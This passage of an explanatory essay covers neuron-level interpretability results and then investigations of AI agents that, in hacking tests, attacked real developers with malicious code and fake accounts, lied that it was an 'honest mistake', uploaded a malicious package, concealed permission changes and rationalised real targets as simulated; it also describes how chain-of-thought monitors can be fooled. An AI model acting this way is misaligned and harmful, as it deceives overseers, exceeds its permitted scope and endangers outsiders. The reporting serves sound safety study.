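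h is the incoming activations, and g and u are two sets of weights. SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU that gives almost zero for strongly negative inputs, so the first part works as a gate. When the gate is open, the second part can make the activation positive or negative. The neuron then multiplies a fixed list of numbers, w, by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. A positive activation pushes the stream towards w and a negative one pushes it in the opposite direction, so the two signs can have quite different effects.

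Treating a neuron's positive and negative poles separately makes sense because anyone who records an activation can see its sign. But a neuron with an unrelated job at each pole then counts as two units with one job each. If 90% of poles have one job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, only 81% of neurons (0.9²) have one job at each pole.

The figure also depends on which activations count. One neuron responds most strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to things like other voyages and steam engines, so the threshold determines whether it counts as representing one topic or several related ones. The figure also changes if researchers count the same idiom in two languages as two things. From small samples of strong activations, Cammarata estimates that about 97% of poles aren't arbitrary mixtures. He doesn't think a single score is very important, but kept one in the essay because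 early readers wanted a rough number.

DeepTech深科技 points out that the two studies used different models, tools and standards, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a fiftyfold improvement.

A blind test is more convincing than either percentage. The researchers picked 200 neurons at random and had AI agents describe them. Agents then used the descriptions to write new texts that should activate each neuron and similar texts that shouldn't. The neurons activated strongly on 76% of the texts meant to activate them and 11% of the similar ones. These figures exclude descriptions that the test couldn't evaluate.

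### Removing, detecting and simulating neurons

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, published the measurements behind the essay as *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a component called the router sends each token to only a few of them. One shared expert handles every token.

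They first tested whether most activations matter. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%.

The 2.9% rise in loss is measured against the intact model. Even a small rise in loss can accompany a large drop in ability. According to the scaling law in the section on prediction, a model with 70 billion weights whose loss rose by 2.9% would predict text about as well as one with half the weights and half the training text, which takes a quarter of the computation to train. This is only a rough guide, since the law comes from other models.

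Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, made the same kind of conversion for sparse autoencoders. Inserting an autoencoder at a single layer usually made a model perform only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. The neurons do much better, but the comparison is uneven because Tigges and colleagues kept the exact values of the strong activations, while an autoencoder has to reconstruct them.

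Next they looked for each neuron's jobs, which they call modes. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped similar cases together. Most neurons had a single mode or one far more important than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated jobs.

A judge model then read a written description of a neuron and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time "vs random text", which is an easy comparison because random text seldom has anything to do with Colorado. Suppose a neuron fires in 100 of 10,000 passages, and the judge is 95% accurate both on those passages and on the rest. It correctly picks out 95 of the 100, but also wrongly picks out 495 of the other 9,900. Only about 16% of the passages it picks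 out would make the neuron fire.

The hardest of these tests was simulation. A model read the description of a neuron and guessed its activation at each token in passages where the neuron is highly active. The researchers removed the real activations, substituted the guesses, and measured how much of the damage from the removal the guesses repaired. They repaired 73% of the maximum that the test allows a simulation to repair. For example, if removing a neuron did 10 units of damage and a simulation could repair at most 8, a score of 73% would mean that the guesses repaired 5.8 units and left 4.2.

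Removing a neuron is also a low baseline for comparison. In reply to Bushnaq, the researcher Leo Gao warned that recovery scores give "misleadingly big numbers" when the baseline sets activations to zero. Later layers may depend on a neuron's usual level, so even a crude guess near that level could undo some of the damage from setting it to zero. Each score also covers only one neuron, and errors could add up if someone simulated thousands at once.

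Even so, the simulation test avoids a problem that affects many interpretability results. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that many interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. They compare this to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. A description of a neuron in a random network might pass the detection test, but it would fail the simulation test because the network can't predict text in the first place, so removing the neuron does no meaningful damage to repair.

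Finally, agents used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be unlikely if the descriptions were vague. But all these results are best for strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's range. Tigges and colleagues report that these activations account for most of a neuron's influence.

### Larger models need more neurons

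Tigges and colleagues took their sparsity figures from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the removal test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The table covers the four families of dense models, which have no separate experts.

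| Family | Weights | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

At one second per label, reading the labels of all the neurons that the largest Gemma model needs for a single token would take about 79 hours. "Sparse" is therefore a misleading word for how much there is to read, although the number of neurons doesn't make any one of them less readable.

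inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's 7.8% leaves out the shared expert. With that expert counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. Ranking all the neurons together reduces the share it needs to 12%.

In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the apparent selectivity of the experts' neurons came from the router, which determines which tokens each expert receives. The neurons looked almost as selective when a simple clustering program sorted the tokens instead. inneratom-ai hasn't yet checked this in Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

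### Ninety per cent and a hundredth of one per cent

The essay attracted a lot of attention. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* describes how it drew the attention of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, during talks with Goodfire. Several specialists were much less impressed. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, gives three of their objections.

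Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and doesn't think it makes the underlying problems any easier. The November measurements provide some evidence for the essay, but they don't show that it makes those problems easier.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes much overall. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) adds that Nanda thinks Cammarata uses the word "readable" too broadly. Nanda's team had already given up on complete reverse-engineering, and clear labels for neurons wouldn't shorten the long chains of thought that existing techniques struggle with.

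ARC's Jacob Hilton put the share of a top model's internal computation that anyone understands at under 0.01%, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

Cammarata and Hilton can both be sincere because they are measuring different things. Cammarata counts parts that someone can describe. Hilton is judging how much of the computation anyone can explain, and a small example shows how far apart these can be. Let A be 1 if a message mentions a medicine and 0 if not, and let B do the same for alcohol. Two neurons receive these numbers:

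first neuron = max(0, A + B)

second neuron = max(0, A + B − 1)

The first fires if the message mentions either, and the second only if it mentions both. Two networks contain exactly these neurons, but combine them differently to decide whether to show a warning:

| Message mentions | First neuron | Second neuron | Network 1: first − second | Network 2: first − 2 × second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medicine only | 1 | 0 | 1 (warning) | 1 (warning) |
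| alcohol only | 1 | 0 | 1 (warning) | 1 (warning) |
| both | 2 | 1 | 1 (warning) | 0 (no warning) |

The labels are complete and correct in both networks, yet the second network gives no warning in the most dangerous case because one of its connections is different. That connection is easy to find in a network this small, but in a large model each output depends on a very large number of connections between neurons.

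Small gaps in understanding also compound. If researchers have a 90% chance of understanding each neuron, independently of the others, their chance of understanding every neuron in a chain of 88 is about 0.01% (0.9⁸⁸). Hilton didn't arrive at the figure this way, and an explanation with a gap may still be useful, but the calculation shows that the two percentages don't contradict each other.

ARC's own standard is even stricter, since ARC wants explanations good enough to predict how often a model will do something without running the model. Hilton's estimate doesn't seem especially harsh by that standard.

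Understanding individual neurons may help predict a model's behaviour more on some tasks than on others. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Recall of a fact may therefore be close to a sum of readable contributions, though a plan to deceive someone over many steps probably isn't.

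Cammarata's best answer to the problem of scale is that AI agents can now do the reading instead of people. His team had agents examine up to 100,000 attribution graphs, while Anthropic's researchers had needed hours to do this kind of analysis for a single short prompt. He expects each explained neuron to make its neighbours easier to explain. He also concedes that some readers have taken his claims too far, that his essay is not a full solution, and that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter.

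### From named neurons to new inputs

Most of Goodfire's tests check predictions of when a neuron will fire, not of what the model will write. Applying the labels to a new prompt requires knowing which neurons the prompt activates. The easy way to find out is to run the model, which also produces the answer.

An accurate label for a neuron can still leave out how the neuron affects the model's answer. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the model more likely to write "John", whether the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper or about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that an automatic description of when the neuron fires didn't mention the name.

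The labels may also depend on the text researchers used to produce them. Shone and Dunlap list this among the older objections to studying neurons, citing work from 2021 in which explanations changed with the dataset. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) wants the Goodfire methods tested on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, on gibberish, on developers' instructions to a model, and on jailbreaks. Models are most likely to behave unexpectedly on unusual text like this, which an attacker can choose. A neuron that activates strongly only on mentions of Colorado in ordinary documents might behave differently on such text.

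Names for neurons should help more when researchers are looking for a behaviour whose trigger they don't know. In Hilton's example, a model misbehaves once its inputs indicate the year 2032. Someone who could recognise three date neurons and follow their connections might find the danger without writing a prompt that triggers it. The names would only show what the neurons detect, so the researcher would still need the connections to explain how they lead to the misbehaviour.

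Some practical evidence supports this. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find behaviours that fine-tuning had hidden in the models. The comparison requires a copy of the model from before the fault appeared, which nobody has if the fault arose in pretraining. Using neurons to steer models also worked about as well as using trained methods. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. This is similar to DeepMind's finding that the linear probe beat sparse autoencoders.

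inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to check the 90% figure. If it holds up, researchers will have a good list of parts, but they still won't know how well the list predicts behaviour. testingthewaters suggests a simple standard for that, which is whether an explanation tells people more about what the model will do than the prompt alone does. Researchers could give two groups of forecasters the same unfamiliar prompts, show the neuron descriptions to only one group, and count how often each group predicts the model's reply.

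## Audits and investigations of real incidents

Audits and investigations of real incidents are the most direct test of whether looking inside a network helps. Researchers who trace how a model produces a rhyme, or label what a neuron responds to, choose what to study. An auditor doesn't know whether the model has a fault at all, and an investigator starts from something a model has already done.

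### Faults planted on purpose

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about reward models, the networks that score answers during training. According to the documents, reward models have 52 odd preferences, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to cater to most of these preferences and not to admit it. The model also catered to preferences that appeared only in the documents, so it had apparently learned a general aim of pleasing reward models.

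The three teams that could inspect the weights and the training data all found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, conversations meant to provoke odd behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, did not find it. The comparison doesn't show how much access to the weights mattered, because someone could have found the invented documents by searching the data for the right words, without looking at any activations.

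A later tool gives clearer evidence. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two networks together. One turns a model's activations into a passage of English, and the other estimates the activations from that passage alone. As with a sparse autoencoder, training reduces the reconstruction error.

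An automated auditor with this tool investigated a deliberately misaligned model better than auditors without it, and could succeed without the model's training data. But the tool's training doesn't require the passages it writes to be true. Both of its networks start as copies of the language model, so a passage can read fluently and still include details that weren't in the activations.

Methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs still compete well with methods that examine its internals. For AuditBench, published in 2026, Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues planted one of 14 hidden behaviours in each of 56 models. Their automated auditor did best with tools that only sent the model varied prompts and read the replies, although tools that read internals sometimes helped. In 2025, Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a secret without revealing it. They uncovered the secret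 most effectively by writing the first words of a reply and letting the model finish.

In all these experiments the researchers could score the answers because they knew what they had planted, but investigators of a real incident have no known answer to check against.

### A test that reached a real developer

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well AI agents can hack. It used capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking and left the agents connected to the internet.

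UK AISI ran the challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Mythos 5 actions came from nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) recounts the most serious run. After permitted methods failed, Mythos 5 concluded that its target installed software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It searched there for something related and chose a project whose developer had no connection to the test. It submitted a malicious code change and used fake accounts to press the developer to accept it. When an outside programmer warned that the code was malicious, Mythos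 5 called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it and tried to add the malicious code again. The developer never accepted the change, and the run ended only when the model reached its token limit.

In six of the other eight runs, Mythos 5 repeatedly tried to guess the password of the computer running the test. AISI found no evidence of real harm from any of this. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

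The set-up was partly to blame, because some versions of the challenge mistakenly put off limits the network needed for the intended solution. In seven of ten runs with that error, Mythos 5 attacked the forbidden network anyway. Like the coding tasks on which models learned to cheat, a task that nobody can finish within the rules rewards breaking them.

In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had mistaken real people for simulated ones, the remedy would be clearer tests. But in August AISI couldn't yet tell "when the agent understood it was taking real world action", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

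### Editing what the model had been told

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied this question for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the run with changes. Long runs exceed the amount of text a model can handle at once, so the software periodically replaces the history with a summary. The researchers stopped the run just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They then edited the summary, removing misleading words such as "persona" and adding up to 16 statements indicating that the developer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real. Another model imitated the internet's responses so that the replays could not harm anyone.

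With each edited summary, they let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns in some replays, and in others they stopped and asked it about the developer and the rules.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking, and with all 16 edits it attacked in all 25 replays. By the arithmetic for clean tests, its true rate of stopping could still be about 11%. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

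The mistaken-identity explanation is at best incomplete, because the summary contained the information and the model could use it to answer a question correctly. Asking Mythos 5 what it would be wrong to do would have reassured a developer who was testing it. Jose and Stastny found a similar gap between opinions and conduct in a much smaller model.

Five of the six other models in the main comparison also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

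Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's alignment training carried over well to direct questions but less well to long, difficult tasks. They couldn't test this because they didn't have details of the training. Their explanation would fit the earlier experiments on reward hacking, where safety training on chat prompts worked much less well for agents.

### Arguments that all pointed one way

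AISI also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for calling the developer simulated. 90% of its answers cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. 17% gave as a reason that a genuine exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider, which assumes that the attack was part of the exercise. Some answers even cited the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation.

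The researchers listed 15 such arguments that they judged clearly invalid. Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model tested, including less capable ones from the same company, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. All 15 supported continuing the task, and Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. However, the researchers knew that the developer was real, and people notice bad arguments more easily when the conclusion is false.

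A separate incident provides a better control. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of a run in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. According to the instructions, the test had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured it.

Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from that run separately, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly labelled new evidence as real in only 1% of its actions.

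Some of that difference is reasonable, because the fresh copies hadn't been told that the internet was out of reach. But enough evidence should outweigh an instruction. Suppose the instruction makes a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and each independent piece of evidence is twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. After seven pieces, the odds favour the real internet by 128 to 99. The run contained hundreds of pieces, though many weren't independent.

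Anthropic's replays also showed that what the model wrote could change without a change in how often it acted harmfully. When the model was about to commit to the upload, stronger signs that the target was real increased how often it wrote that the target might be real, from about 11% of replays to 88%. It still took the harmful action in about 45% of replays, the same rate as without those signs. Only one explicit statement that a server was live on the public internet stopped it from using that route.

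### What the activations added

AISI based its conclusions on replays, written reasoning and answers to questions. For the PyPI incident, Anthropic also looked inside the model, using natural language autoencoders and a tool that measures how closely an activation resembles the usual activation before a given word. The Jacobian lens and attribution graphs are also white-box methods.

The autoencoder's passages indicated that something was real at 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning called its surroundings simulated. In one case the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout, but the passage described a real payment page. Activations associated with words like "probably" and "perhaps" occurred at 11.6% of tokens when the model described its environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched set.

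These signals could mean that the model had doubts it didn't write down, or the activations might record that a page looked genuine without that information affecting the next action. Reading a passage can't show which explanation is right. In the rhyme experiment, researchers settled this kind of question by suppressing a feature and watching the output change.

When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 whether its actions were harmless, 4% of the reassuring answers produced passages about rationalisation, such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that this may be harmless, since the model was writing an argument for continuing and the passage may simply have described that text. The company considers the evidence from internals weak and inconclusive, and puts more trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions.

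A case from an earlier model was clearer. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes how Claude Mythos Preview gave itself a permission it shouldn't have had, removed the traces, and called this tidying up. Researchers found that representations of "concealment" and "strategic manipulation" were active, and a tool that puts activations into words labelled the step a "cleanup to avoid detection". The actions were already suspicious, but the activations also contradicted the model's innocent explanation.

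A model's internals can also reveal things missing from its written output. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which the model had recognised a test but hadn't said so, and confirmed them with other methods. This could help with a problem described in the section on prediction, that the developer doesn't know what share of tests a model recognises.

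### How written reasoning becomes less informative

In July, Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that judgement and said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what the model said.

Training can make a model's chain of thought less informative. If a reward depends on its content, training favours thoughts that score well, whether or not they reflect how the model reached its answer. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the company's August 2026 report, lists the exposure of written reasoning to grading as a concern.

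The earlier formula for training by reward shows the danger. Suppose a model cheats in 10% of its runs and writes this down in nine out of ten of them. A grader now takes off two points for any chain of thought that mentions cheating, with β = 0.5:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No cheating | 90% | 98.7% |
| Cheating that the model writes down | 9% | 0.2% |
| Cheating that it doesn't write down | 1% | 1.1% |

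Cheating falls sharply, but a monitor that reads the reasoning now catches about 14% of the cheating that remains, down from 90% before.

Biased reasoning causes a different problem because it can mislead the monitor. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reviews chains of thought afterwards and found that it would have missed the PyPI incident. The model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and that nobody was being harmed.

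GPT-6 Astra presents a third difficulty. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges to test whether the July behaviour occurred more generally. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and how often it stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that results were fabricated |
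|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

Astra was right, since another model was inventing the results. Its attacks still broke the rules of the task, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do to a real person. AISI therefore left Astra out of its main analysis of the July replays.

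A developer also can't dismiss bad conduct just because a model writes that nothing is real. OpenAI has reported such statements in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was genuine. Suppose one run in a thousand is a simulation, and a model makes such statements in 89% of simulations and 0.76% of real runs. Then about nine in ten of the runs with these statements would be real. The two rates come from different settings, so this is only an illustration, but it supports AISI's advice to treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model calls its surroundings simulated.

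### Noticing a fault while it happens

AISI's security staff discovered the July incident by noticing data leaving a test system through an anonymity network, not by inspecting a model's internals. They noticed it on July 28, three days after the activity began, and contained it within about an hour.

In another incident that month, agents in a hacking test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report that its monitor of the agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running.

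The investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, worked from about 1,300 transcripts. They found that agents had made small changes to about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. They couldn't question the main model afterwards, and Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in their 91-page report. Activations would have provided separate evidence, although DeepMind's team had already warned that existing techniques work poorly on long agent runs.

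Simple monitors look more promising for this purpose than detailed explanations. A classifier can read activations, as the low-compute first stage of Anthropic's newer filters does, but it only has to recognise an attack, not explain it. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents, and that the hacking classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. These results come from replaying known incidents, so they don't show how many unfamiliar ones the monitors would catch.

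### Foreseeing it

Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic rated its behaviour as "roughly comparable to Opus 4.8". In AISI's later simulations, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 8%. The true gap may be smaller, because most of the Opus runs hit a length limit before they finished.

Anthropic acknowledges that its audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tested a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained some signs that it was simulated and others that it was real. This was a failure of test design, like OpenAI's lack of a test for sycophancy, and access to the weights didn't make up for it. Redwood Research quotes Anthropic's conclusion in April that the earlier Mythos Preview had no "unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk". Anthropic regards the later incidents as severe cases of known faults,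 so they don't strictly contradict that conclusion, but they show that it was a poor guide to how severe those faults could be.

Once people knew to look for this behaviour, ordinary tests could find it in advance. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the institute found it in Astra before OpenAI released the model to the public. The method did not require an explanation of how Astra works internally.

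The same tests may become less informative as models learn to recognise them. Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 attacked far less often, and the company suggests that better alignment training helped. But Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of AISI's simulations, and the newer models did so much more often. AISI therefore can't tell how much of the improvement is real. A reliable way to detect when a model recognises a test without saying so would be especially useful here, but it would also have to show that the recognition changed the model's behaviour.

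### Removing it without damage

Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. Transcripts from reward training contained examples, but these didn't become more common as training went on, so the tasks don't seem to have rewarded the habit directly. Adding more alignment exercises to the reward training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Anthropic found this fix by changing the training and measuring the result, rather than by finding the fault in the weights and editing it. The change could still have weakened other abilities, which is the effect that experiments on the alignment tax measure.

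Reminding Mythos 5 of the permitted targets helped only briefly. When Anthropic inserted the reminder immediately before the model's next action, the model stopped in 90% of replays. When three of the model's own turns came between the reminder and that action, it stopped in 40%.

A different instruction worked better on another model. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model lost its assigned target when a machine shut down automatically, and it broke into other companies' systems while looking for it. The original instructions had offered no way to stop. In replays, the researchers told the model that it could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment made it impossible. Every time they resumed the run near the shutdown, the model gave up within four turns. Stopping lost little useful work because the task was already impossible, but a model might also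 use the option to abandon tasks that are merely hard.

UK AISI no longer allows internet access by default in these tests. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the institute argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Removing internet access is suitable for a test, but many customers buy agents because they can use the internet.
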